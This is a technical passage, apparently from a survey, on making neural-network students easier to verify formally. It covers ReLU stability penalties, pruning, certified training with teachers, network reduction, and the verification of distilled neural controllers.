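One student may take hundreds of times longer to verify than another with the same layers and almost the same accuracy. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained one small ReLU architecture in several ways on MNIST's handwritten digits. They then used an exact MILP verifier to try to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not change the predicted digit. With a limit of an hour per image, the verifier proved this for 19 per cent of images on one version of the network, which had a test accuracy of 99.17 per cent. On another version, with a test accuracy of 98.99 per cent, it proved this for 89 per cent of images with a limit of two minutes each.

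The two versions differ only in their weights, which determine how many ReLUs are unstable in a given region. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. Zero weights also help because they remove variables from the solver's constraints and tighten the bounds on later units. A developer can therefore speed up verification by training for these properties, but some of the methods make the student match its teacher less closely.

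### Penalising unstable units

For an unstable ReLU, the bounds l and u on its input have opposite signs, so the product l·u is negative. Xiao and colleagues turned this into a training penalty, the ReLU stability loss, by summing

−tanh(1 + l·u)

over the hidden units. A plain count of unstable units would be useless as a loss, because small changes in the weights usually leave a count unchanged and so give gradient descent no direction. The tanh replaces the count with a smooth step.

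| Unit | l | u | 1 + l·u | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.999 |
| Unstable | −1 | 3 | −2 | 0.964 |

For the unstable unit, the penalty's derivative is about −0.21 with respect to l and 0.07 with respect to u. Gradient descent therefore raises l three times as fast as it lowers u, which moves the unit towards the nearer of its two stable states, always on. For the stable unit, both derivatives are close to zero.

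The penalty has almost no effect on a very unstable unit. With l = −5 and u = 5, the penalty's derivatives are below 10⁻¹⁹. Training can also reduce the penalty without making anything easier to verify. For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, dividing the weights and bias by ten shrinks the interval to between −0.1 and 0.3 and lowers the penalty to −0.75. The unit is still unstable, and the next layer can restore the original function by multiplying its weights on that unit by ten. Counting the unstable units is therefore safer than relying on the penalty's value.

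Xiao and colleagues computed l and u with interval arithmetic, a fast method explained below. Its bounds are wider than the verifier's, so the penalty covers every unstable unit and some stable ones. A penalty light enough to lower test accuracy by less than half a point made verification on MNIST 4 to 13 times faster. A heavier penalty left only 16 per cent as many unstable units and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one point. On CIFAR-10 the speed-up was 1.6 to 3.7 times. These times come from a 2018 verifier running on eight processor cores, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

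| Data and pixel radius | Test accuracy, without → with penalty | Proved robust within 120 seconds, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 |

In the last row, the penalty nearly tripled the share of images with a proof but lowered accuracy by ten points. It probably didn't make the network more robust. The share of images that withstood a strong attack fell from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent, and the true share of robust images can't be higher than that. The number of proofs rose because the verifier finished more often.

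These networks were trained without a teacher. In distillation, the penalty would be an extra term in the student's loss, competing with the terms that match the teacher. If all of the student's units are stable in a region, the student is linear there and can't match a teacher that curves. The resulting error depends on the size of the region. The best straight-line approximation to tanh has an error of at most about 0.0005 over an interval of width 0.1 and 0.05 over an interval of width 1, but 0.32 over the range from −3 to 3. Robustness regions around images are usually narrow, and the student can use a different linear piece for each one. A controller's region may cover its entire operating range, so a strong penalty would do more harm there.

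A student whose units are all stable may still not be robust. It is linear near an image, but a linear function can be steep, so the student can still reproduce a teacher whose output changes sharply there.

### Sparser weights and steadier units

The large difference described at the start of this section came mostly from sparsity. Xiao and colleagues began with a network trained to resist attacks and added three measures one at a time. An ℓ1 penalty, a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives many weights towards zero. Pruning then sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. Finally, "ReLU pruning" replaces a unit with zero if it is on for fewer than 10 per cent of the training images, and makes it linear if it is off for fewer than 10 per cent.

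| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-resistant training only | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22 |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99 | 89.13 | 12 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6 |

(The first row covers 100 images with a limit of an hour each, and the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes.)

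All this lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a point, but the student may still match the teacher less closely. A unit that is on for 9 per cent of the training images may reproduce the teacher's behaviour on those images, and ReLU pruning deletes it. A developer can repair part of the damage by pruning before training ends and then continuing to fit the student to the teacher's outputs.

Other methods start from a trained network. In *VNN* (2023), Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar solve an optimisation problem to modify the network so that it is easier to verify. On MNIST and two sets of medical recordings, the modified networks yielded robustness proofs substantially more often and in less time, with no major loss of accuracy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025) that this method uses MILP to make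 the network sparse, which may take too long for large networks.

Bias shaping, which Xu, Mozumder and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the biases of unstable units during training. In a simplified version, suppose a unit's input ranges from −0.2 to 3. Adding 0.2 to its bias keeps the unit always on, and the next layer can subtract the extra 0.2 from its output. The corrected output equals the original whenever the original input was positive and is at most 0.2 too low otherwise. The error from such a change is therefore small if the unit is only slightly unstable and large if its range extends far on both sides of zero.

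Without using bounds, Liu and colleagues search within the permitted radius of each training image x for an altered image x′ that changes the network's internal state as much as possible, then train the network to reduce that change. In each hidden layer, the loss compares the direction of the vector of unit inputs at x with its direction at x′. At the output, it compares the two sets of class probabilities. Direction is only a rough substitute for counting units that switch on or off. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) point in almost the same direction, even though the second unit has switched off.

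Liu and colleagues compared this method with the ReLU stability loss on MNIST, using ReLU networks trained without a teacher. They trained the networks for a radius of 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images, allowing 120 seconds for each. The figures below are percentages for a radius of 0.2.

| Network size (parameters) | Method | Test accuracy | Stable units | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
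| 0.16 million | ReLU stability loss | 98.9 | 25.2 | 79.0 |
| 0.16 million | Liu and colleagues | 98.8 | 64.5 | 92.2 |
| 0.17 million | ReLU stability loss | 99.2 | 20.5 | 71.8 |
| 0.17 million | Liu and colleagues | 98.9 | 68.0 | 91.8 |
| 1.9 million | ReLU stability loss | 99.3 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 million | Liu and colleagues | 99.0 | 68.7 | 46.3 |

Using both methods together on the largest network raised the share of proofs to 88.5 per cent and lowered accuracy to 98.8 per cent. But a high proportion of stable units doesn't guarantee that the verifier will finish, because a large network can still have too many unstable units to split. At a radius of 0.3, the largest network trained by Liu and colleagues' method alone had 52.5 per cent stable units, and the verifier proved nothing.

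This method would pull a student further from a sensitive teacher than the stability loss would, because it trains the student to give the same output at x and x′ even where the teacher's output changes. For a surrogate, dropping the output term and matching the teacher's output at x′ would make more sense. The hidden-layer terms would still discourage large changes.

### Certified training with a teacher

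Certified training puts a simple verifier inside the training loop. The usual choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a range of values for every input through the network. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres μ and radii r, the layer's linear part produces ranges with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies an increasing activation, such as ReLU or tanh, to the two ends of each range.

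These bounds are fast to compute but loose. In the first section's example, the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 without accounting for both units receiving the same x, so its bounds on the difference are −1 and 1. Its upper bound of 1 is looser than even the 0.75 from the relaxed linear program.

For a classifier, IBP gives the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. Certified training computes the ordinary classification loss from these worst-case leads, which gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the region. The resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate. Adversarial training instead searches for a damaging input x′ in the region and trains on that, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. It produces networks that are more accurate and withstand attacks well, but verifiers can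 prove very little about them. The best recent methods combine the two, for example as

(1 − α)·(loss at x′) + α·(IBP loss),

where α may be as small as 0.01 for narrow regions and around 0.5 for wide ones.

Two papers from 2026 add an adversarially trained teacher to such a mixture. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, presents CC-Dist, which matches the student's features, meaning the values that enter its last layer, to the teacher's. Let tᵢ be the teacher's feature i on the unaltered image, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the ends of a range for the student's feature. This range runs from the feature's value at x′ part of the way, by a fraction α, to its IBP bounds. CC-Dist adds a multiple of

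Σᵢ max{(aᵢ − tᵢ)², (bᵢ − tᵢ)²}

to the loss, so it penalises the end of each range that lies farther from the teacher.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces a simpler method, AD-CERT. It keeps the mixture above but replaces the true label in the loss at x′ with the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image.

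In the main experiments of both papers, the teacher and student are ReLU networks with the same seven-layer architecture. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the student classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within the time limit. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, and ImageNet64 has 1,000.

| Method, data and radius | Standard accuracy, without → with teacher | Certified accuracy, without → with teacher |
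|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 → 81.59 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CC-Dist, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 → 55.18 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| CC-Dist, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 → 43.86 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
| CC-Dist, ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 → 28.62 | 13.56 → 14.12 |
| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18 → 99.25 | 98.37 → 98.53 |
| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74 → 98.85 | 93.90 → 93.98 |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 → 79.21 | 64.41 → 65.08 |
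| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 → 53.69 | 35.41 → 35.84 |
| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 → 40.06 | 27.73 → 28.19 |

The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs with the same code, so they isolate the teacher's effect well. The teacher adds one to two and a half points of standard accuracy and about a point or less of certified accuracy. For AD-CERT, the figures without a teacher come from an earlier benchmark of the same mixture with true labels. AD-CERT's four-point gain on TinyImageNet is probably due to other settings, because De Palma reached 41.20 per cent standard accuracy with that mixture and no teacher.

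De Palma estimates that the distilled students also take 55 to 75 per cent longer to verify than the same networks trained without a teacher. The distilled students retain more of the behaviour that made their teachers hard to verify, but they are still far easier to verify than the teachers. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the student and 1.2 per cent for the teacher.

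De Palma also distilled a tanh teacher into a tanh student on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Distillation raised standard accuracy from 71.29 to 72.38 per cent and certified accuracy from 47.39 to 49.42 per cent. The verification framework used for the other experiments didn't support tanh, so De Palma used a weaker verifier that only computes bounds. Distillation works with smooth activations, but neither paper distils a smooth teacher into a ReLU student. Using different architectures for the teacher and student may reduce the benefit. On TinyImageNet, a more accurate residual teacher produced a student with lower certified accuracy than a teacher with the student's own architecture did (26.09 against 27.40 per cent), though the residual teacher had trained for fewer epochs.

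### A robust student of a fragile teacher

Suppose the teacher and student both classify an image x correctly, and the verifier proves that the student's class stays the same throughout a region around x. If the teacher misclassifies some x′ in that region, the two networks disagree at x′. So when the teacher is fragile, proving the student robust also proves that it no longer imitates the teacher throughout the region, which makes it a worse surrogate even though it is a better network to deploy.

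Melis and colleagues tested a case close to this one by replacing AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Ordinary training gives a classifier almost no robustness at this radius, yet the student's certified accuracy fell only from 35.85 to 35.37 per cent. The student's robustness must therefore have come mainly from the rest of the training loss, and proofs about the student provide no evidence about the teacher.

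Even when the teacher is robust, the student differs from it considerably. Melis and colleagues' teacher for this radius has a standard accuracy of 73.55 per cent and its student has 53.69 per cent, so the two disagree on at least 19.86 per cent of the unaltered test images.

Part of the problem is that both papers compare the student's behaviour at the altered image x′ with the teacher's behaviour at the original x, whereas a surrogate should match the teacher at x′. Both also tested matching at x′, with little loss of accuracy. In AD-CERT at 8/255, it lowers standard accuracy from 53.69 to 51.79 per cent and certified accuracy from 35.85 to 35.03. In CC-Dist, it lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point at either radius. Matching the teacher at x′ doesn't remove the whole conflict, because the IBP loss still trains the student to be robust around the true label.

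Training only on unaltered images doesn't produce a faithful student either. Melis and colleagues also distilled an adversarially trained teacher using only unaltered CIFAR-10 images and no IBP loss. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on unaltered images, at 89.89 against 88.67 per cent. But under a standard set of attacks at a radius of 2/255, it classified only 30.72 per cent of images correctly, compared with 72.41 per cent for the teacher. For about 42 per cent of the test images, the attacks probably found a nearby point where the student is wrong and the teacher is right. A verifier would correctly report these as counterexamples for the student, but most of them would give the developer no information about the teacher. When Melis and colleagues instead trained the student on altered images, it classified 73.62 per cent correctly under the attacks.

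### Matching the teacher's gradients

Another way to make a student follow its teacher between training points is to match their gradients as well as their outputs. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, add the term

‖∇ₓL_s(x) − ∇ₓL_t(x)‖₂

to the usual distillation loss, where L_s and L_t are the student's and teacher's classification losses on the true label. The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in each input. This method doesn't search for altered images during training, so it is cheaper than adversarial distillation.

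Shao and colleagues prove that if the teacher's class is constant within some radius of each data point, the student's class is too. They assume that the student's distillation loss is exactly zero on every data point and that both networks are linear throughout the regions concerned. Taken literally, the first assumption is impossible, because the loss includes a term for the true label that no finite scores can reduce to zero. A tanh or GELU teacher never satisfies the second exactly.

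Without that term, the argument is complete for two classes. Zero loss then means the two networks have the same difference between the class scores at x and the same gradient of that difference. If both networks are linear throughout the region, they agree everywhere in it.

With three or more classes, the loss gradient fixes only one weighted combination of the score gradients. Suppose the teacher's scores are constant near x and classes 2 and 3 are equally likely. A student can match the teacher's scores at x while its score for class 2 rises in some direction and its score for class 3 falls at the same rate. Its loss gradient at x is zero, like the teacher's, but if the rate is high enough, the score for class 2 exceeds that of the correct class somewhere in the region. Matching the gradient of every score difference would rule out such a student.

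Shao and colleagues also give a bound that requires neither assumption. Let γ_s and γ_t be the largest amounts by which each network's loss departs from its linear approximation at x, anywhere within a radius δ. Then for every permitted change e,

|L_s(x + e) − L_t(x + e)| ≤ γ_s + γ_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + δ·‖∇ₓL_s(x) − ∇ₓL_t(x)‖.

The derivation still works if |L_s(x) − L_t(x)| replaces the sum of the two losses, and the bound is then much tighter for a good student. If each pixel may change by up to δ, the last term must use the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of the Euclidean norm used in training. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, that sum can be up to 55 times the Euclidean norm, so a small training penalty doesn't guarantee a small bound. The curvature terms γ_s and γ_t also still have to be computed over the whole region.

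On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained WideResNet, a ReLU network in its standard form, into MobileNetV2, which uses capped ReLUs. Gradient matching raised the student's accuracy under attack from 5.97 to 17.81 per cent and improved its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, they distilled vision transformers, which normally use GELU, into the ReLU network ResNet-18. The student's accuracy under attack could match or exceed the teacher's, which suggests that the method can work when the teacher and student use different activations. Shao and colleagues tested the students only against attacks and didn't run a verifier on them.

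Gradient matching makes the student more like the teacher, including in its fragility, so it suits a surrogate better than certified training does. It does not directly reduce the number of unstable units, but a developer could combine it with an ℓ1 penalty and a light stability penalty, which simplify the student without requiring it to be robust. None of the experiments described here tests that combination.

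### Reductions that leave the student's function unchanged

After training, a developer can remove the stable units without losing fidelity. A unit that is always off contributes nothing, and a unit that is always on is linear, so it can be merged with others. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) automate this with a tool called REDNet in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*.

One of their examples has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and five hidden ReLUs. Bounds show that one ReLU is always off and three are always on. Call the output of the remaining, unstable ReLU v. Substituting the linear formulas for the three always-on units gives the network's two outputs as

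y₁ = (a − b + 1) − v,  y₂ = (3a + b + 7) + v.

Many verifiers accept only networks in which each layer feeds the next, so REDNet passes the linear parts through two new ReLUs that are always on instead of connecting the inputs directly to the outputs. The expression 3a + b + 7 is at least 3, so it passes through a ReLU unchanged. The expression a − b + 1 can be as low as −1, so REDNet uses ReLU(a − b + 2) and subtracts 1 afterwards. The new network has three hidden units instead of five and gives the same outputs for every input in the region.

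REDNet can replace any number of always-on units in a layer with as many units as the next layer has. It starts at the last hidden layer, which usually feeds only a few outputs, and works backwards. It also converts residual networks into plain sequences of layers. Unlike R4V's "linearize" operation, REDNet doesn't change the function the network computes.

Zhong and colleagues found that REDNet reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 at best. Verification sped up much less, by a factor of 1.5 for α,β-CROWN and 1.6 for VeriNet, another complete verifier. REDNet keeps all the unstable units, so the verifier may need just as many case splits, but each split takes less computation because the network is smaller. REDNet therefore complements the training methods above, which reduce the number of splits and also leave more stable units for it to remove.

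The reduced network is equivalent to the original only within the region used to compute the bounds, so a developer has to build a new one for each region and should keep deploying the original student. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, instead look for units that are stable on every valid input, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the compressed network can replace the original for all valid inputs.

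Proving that a unit is stable is harder than proving it unstable, which takes only one input that turns it on and another that turns it off. Serra and colleagues first run the training data through the network and remove every unit that appears in both states from the list of candidates. An MILP solver then searches for inputs that put as many of the remaining units as possible into a state not yet seen. When the solver proves that no input can put any of them into an unseen state, all the units still on the list are stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was typically 183 times faster than the previous method.

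Fewer units are stable over the whole input space than in a small region, so the savings are smaller. With an ℓ1 penalty weak enough not to reduce accuracy, Serra and colleagues removed about 20 per cent of the units and 40 per cent of the connections from MNIST classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they removed up to 56 per cent of the connections. Their largest networks had five layers of 100 units or two layers of 800, a realistic size for a student that has to pass exact verification.

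A verifier can also use stability while it runs. Once it has fixed some units as on or off, it is checking only part of the region, where other units may be stable. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) detects these units during the search, which can speed up the proof without changing the student.

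## Distilling neural controllers

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. The properties that matter describe the machine's behaviour over time, so verifying them has to cover the machine as well as the network. For example, proving that a car's steering command always lies between −1 and 1 doesn't prove that the car stays on the road.

### The closed loop

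A controller reads the state of a system, such as a car's position and heading, and computes a control input, such as a turning rate. The system, which engineers call the plant, moves to a new state, and the controller reads that state in turn. If κ is the controller and f describes the plant,

uₖ = κ(xₖ),  xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Many plants move continuously, in which case f gives the state's rate of change and the control stays fixed between readings.

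A reach-avoid property requires the system to reach a target region within a given time, without entering a forbidden region, from every starting state in a given set. To prove it, a tool computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach. The exact set is rarely computable, so the tool computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If this larger set overlaps the forbidden region, the tool returns "unknown", because the system may never reach the overlapping part.

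Everett explains that when the bounds on a controller's output are loose, the error compounds over time. Suppose the plant is xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ and the controller is u = −0.7x, so the state halves at every step. A crude analysis tracks only the range of each quantity. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, and the computed range for the next state is ±1.9. Reaching 1.9 would require x = 1 and u = 0.7 at the same time, which never happens. After five steps the computed range is about ±25, while the true range is about ±0.03.

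Better tools approximate the controller by a function of the state, usually a polynomial, and add an error band. The bands still accumulate. If each step adds an error of up to w, and the loop stretches existing errors by a factor L, the total after n steps is up to

w·(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = w·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With w = 0.01 and L = 1.2, this is 0.26 after 10 steps and 1.87 after 20. With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02.

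Encoding the network exactly doesn't remove all of this error. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool Sherlock analyses ReLU controllers. Sherlock fits a polynomial to the network and solves an MILP to bound the polynomial's error. It then uses another program, Flow*, to enclose the solutions of the plant's differential equations. The MILP can represent the ReLUs exactly, but the polynomial and the enclosure are both approximations, so verification of the closed loop is incomplete even when the verifier used for the network is complete.

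Discrete-time linear plants are an exception. Their next state is a linear function of the state and the control, so one MILP can contain a copy of the network for every step. But the MILP grows quickly. A student with 40 unstable ReLUs at each step needs 1,600 binary variables over 40 steps.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists SMT solvers, MILP and convex optimisation as the established ways to verify closed loops. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, point out that exact methods remain hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. They train a controller together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which any two trajectories move closer together. This corresponds to a factor L below 1, so errors die out.

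### How steep controllers affect the tools

Fan and colleagues noticed that some tools fail when the controller has a large Lipschitz constant, meaning that its output can change quickly as the state changes. They tested this on a plant with two state variables,

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u·x₂² − x₁,

where the dots denote rates of change. They trained nine networks to imitate the same optimal controller and asked whether the system would reach a target region. L in the table is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

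| Tool | Network's activations | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | 9.34 | Proved | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | 100 | Unknown at step 30 | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | 390 | Unknown at step 5 | 13 hours |
| Verisig | tanh | 11.3 | Unknown at step 22 | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | tanh | 100 | Unknown at step 14 | 11.2 s |
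| Verisig | tanh | 400 | Unknown at step 5 | 3.0 s |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 8.3 | Proved | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 50 | Proved | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 93.6 | Proved | 6.0 s |

ReachNN accepts any network with a known Lipschitz constant. It approximates the network by a polynomial, measures the error at a grid of sample states, and allows for what might happen between them. If the state's j-th coordinate has a range of width dⱼ, cut into pⱼ pieces, this allowance is

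L·√(Σⱼ (dⱼ/pⱼ)²).

If L doubles, keeping the same bound therefore requires twice as many pieces along every coordinate. With three state variables, that takes eight times as many samples.

Smooth activations satisfy differential equations. The slope of tanh, for example, is 1 − tanh². Verisig uses this property to rewrite the whole network as differential equations, which it analyses together with the plant. It does not explicitly use L, but its approximation error still grew much faster for the steeper networks.

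Sherlock proved the property for all three ReLU networks, while Verisig proved it for none of the tanh networks, which supports using ReLU students for control. However, the tools differ in much more than the activations they accept, and Sherlock's steepest network had an L of only 93.6. The test also covers only one small plant and 2019 versions of the tools.

### Training with two objectives

To make steep controllers easier to verify, Fan and colleagues distil them into flatter ones. The student has parameters θ and learns from states sampled across the state space, which the teacher labels. One loss measures the regression error, and the other measures how far the student's Lipschitz bound is from a target:

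J_loss = average of (κ(x; θ) − κ_teacher(x))²
J_lip = (L_θ − L_target)²

L_θ is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, with a factor of ¼ for each sigmoid layer. This product is quick to compute but can overestimate the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a ReLU network can compute the function x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices each have a norm of √2, so the product is 2, although the function's slope is 1 everywhere. Reducing L_θ can therefore help ReachNN, which uses such a bound, without lowering the controller's true Lipschitz constant.

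Fan and colleagues compute the gradients of the two losses, g_loss and g_lip, separately and combine them according to the angle between them. A weighted sum of the losses would be simpler, but its weights are hard to tune.

If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, the update follows its bisector. The update's length is the average of the two gradients' projections onto that line. The bisector makes the same angle with both gradients, so a long gradient can't determine the direction on its own.

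If the angle is more than 90 degrees, reducing one loss directly would increase the other. The update then removes the conflicting part of g_loss:

g = g_loss − (g_loss·g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²)·g_lip.

The printed formula omits the square, so it is correct only for a gradient of length one. Suppose g_loss = (4, 0) and g_lip = (−3, 3). Their dot product is −12, so g = (4, 0) + (12/18)·(−3, 3) = (2, 2). Since g is perpendicular to g_lip, a small step against g reduces the regression error and leaves the Lipschitz loss almost unchanged.

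This rule alone would keep reducing the regression error even after the student was accurate enough. So once the error falls below a threshold, the algorithm reverses the roles and removes from g_lip the part that conflicts with g_loss. The threshold varies randomly between 0.5 and 1.5 times a chosen tolerance, which helps the training escape poor solutions. Training stops when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, when either becomes zero, or when the algorithm estimates that it can't reduce the Lipschitz bound further.

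### The Dubins car

Fan and colleagues tested the method on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed v and can only change its heading θ:

ẋ = v·cos θ,  ẏ = v·sin θ,  θ̇ = u.

The car had to drive through a corridor, avoid a square obstacle and be inside a target region at the 40th step. The teacher had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and a tanh output, which kept the steering input between −1 and 1. It had learned from 1.3 million examples computed by an optimal controller. A second teacher used tanh throughout. Each student had the same architecture and activations as its teacher.

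| Tool | Activations of teacher and student | Network | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | Teacher | 244.3 | Unknown at step 15 | 13 hours |
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | Student | 100.0 | Unknown at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| ReachNN | ReLU, with a tanh output | Student | 13.1 | Proved | 4,657 s |
| Verisig | tanh | Teacher | 348.6 | Unknown at step 6 | 15 s |
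| Verisig | tanh | Student | 150.4 | Unknown at step 14 | 12 s |
| Verisig | tanh | Student | 17.1 | Unknown at step 18 | 12 s |

Reducing L from 244.3 to 13.1 makes the error ReachNN must allow for between samples almost 19 times smaller on the same grid. With three state variables, the teacher would need about 6,500 times as many samples to get the same allowance. For the tanh controllers, distilling into another smooth network gave a similar reduction in L and let Verisig get three times as far, but it still did not finish.

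In simulation, the teacher and both ReLU students seemed to satisfy the property, but they drove differently. The flattest student turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. The regression tolerance was 0.05. If that is a mean squared error, as the loss definition implies, it allows a typical steering error of 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. These differences don't weaken Fan and colleagues' proof, because they planned to deploy the student. A proof for the teacher would have to add the worst-case difference between teacher and student at every step.

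The student was easier to verify but no smaller than its teacher, and its tanh output meant that it wasn't piecewise linear. A developer who wants an exact encoding can replace the tanh with a clip, which needs only two ReLUs:

clip(z) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(z + 1)).

This returns z when z is between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise. ReLU controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions can also be converted exactly into decision trees. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) found that the trees were up to 21 times faster to verify.

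A lower Lipschitz constant L probably helps less when the student is a pure ReLU network and the verifier encodes it exactly. Sherlock took six seconds regardless of L, and a network with a low L can have as many unstable units as one with a high L. A lower L may still help with the plant, because a controller that reacts less sharply can reduce how much the control loop amplifies errors.

### Distilling several controllers into one

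Engineers often have several controllers for the same plant, each better in some states than in others. In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine such controllers, or experts, and distil the result into one network. They first use reinforcement learning to train a network that weights each expert according to the current state. The combined control is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, clipped to the permitted range. This mixture performs well, but it contains every expert as well as the weighting network, and the tools they used couldn't verify it.

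The student learns to reproduce the mixture's output u at each state s. With some probability, the training moves the state by a small amount δ in the direction that most increases the student's error. It then minimises

‖κ(s + δ) − u‖² + λ·(sum of the squared weights).

Both terms tend to make the student flatter and less sensitive to noisy measurements. Like the adversarial methods in the previous section, they also make it a less accurate copy of a teacher whose output changes sharply with its input.

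Wang and colleagues tested the method on an oscillator, a cart balancing a pole, and a system with three state variables. The experts were neural networks, except for one polynomial controller in the three-variable system. The paper doesn't report which activation functions the experts or the student used. The table gives the percentage of 500 random starting states from which the system stayed safe in simulation. The "plain" student learned from the same mixture without the altered states or the weight penalty.

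| System | Better expert | Mixture | Plain student | Robust student | L, plain → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 85.0 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 20.5 → 7.6 |
| Three variables | 91.0 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 12.1 → 7.1 |
| Cart and pole | 84.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 126.1 → 72.5 |

Most of the gain in safety came from mixing the experts. The mixture and the two students differ by at most seven of the 500 starting states, which could be chance. The robust student had a clearer advantage when an attacker altered the measured state. Under attack, the robust student's safe percentage was 98.8 on the oscillator and 98.2 on the three-variable system, compared with 95.2 and 91.6 for the plain student.

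The difference in verification time was much larger. For the oscillator, Wang and colleagues computed an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If all of those states are safe, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. This took about 32 minutes for the robust student and about 11 hours for the plain one. For the three-variable system, they computed the reachable set over 15 steps from a very small box of starting states. The tool proved the robust student safe within minutes, but it crashed after 12 steps with the plain student, whose L was less than twice as large.

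These proofs cover only part of what the simulations tested. The safety percentages under attack come entirely from simulation, because the tools couldn't bound the effect of the altered measurements tightly enough in a reasonable time.

### Imitating model predictive control

In some control problems, a verifier can encode both the teacher and the student exactly. The usual example is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller finds the sequence of controls that minimises a predicted cost over the next N steps while keeping states and controls within their limits. It applies the first control, observes the new state and solves the problem again. Solving the problem at every step can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a network to imitate the solutions, with the optimisation program as the teacher instead of a neural network.

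If the plant and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, MPC computes the control as a piecewise-linear function of the state, so a ReLU network, which is also piecewise linear, is a natural student. Storing all the pieces in a table is often impractical. In one example from *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021), adding a second control input increased the number of pieces from 2,235 to 9,161.

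An MILP doesn't need a list of the pieces, because it can encode the conditions that identify the optimal control. Consider the small problem of choosing z as close as possible to x subject to z ≤ 1, with cost ½(z − x)². Its solution satisfies z = x − λ, where λ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the limit pushes z down. The limit can push only when z has reached it, so either λ = 0 or z = 1. A binary variable β and a large constant M express this choice:

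0 ≤ λ ≤ M·β,  0 ≤ 1 − z ≤ M·(1 − β).

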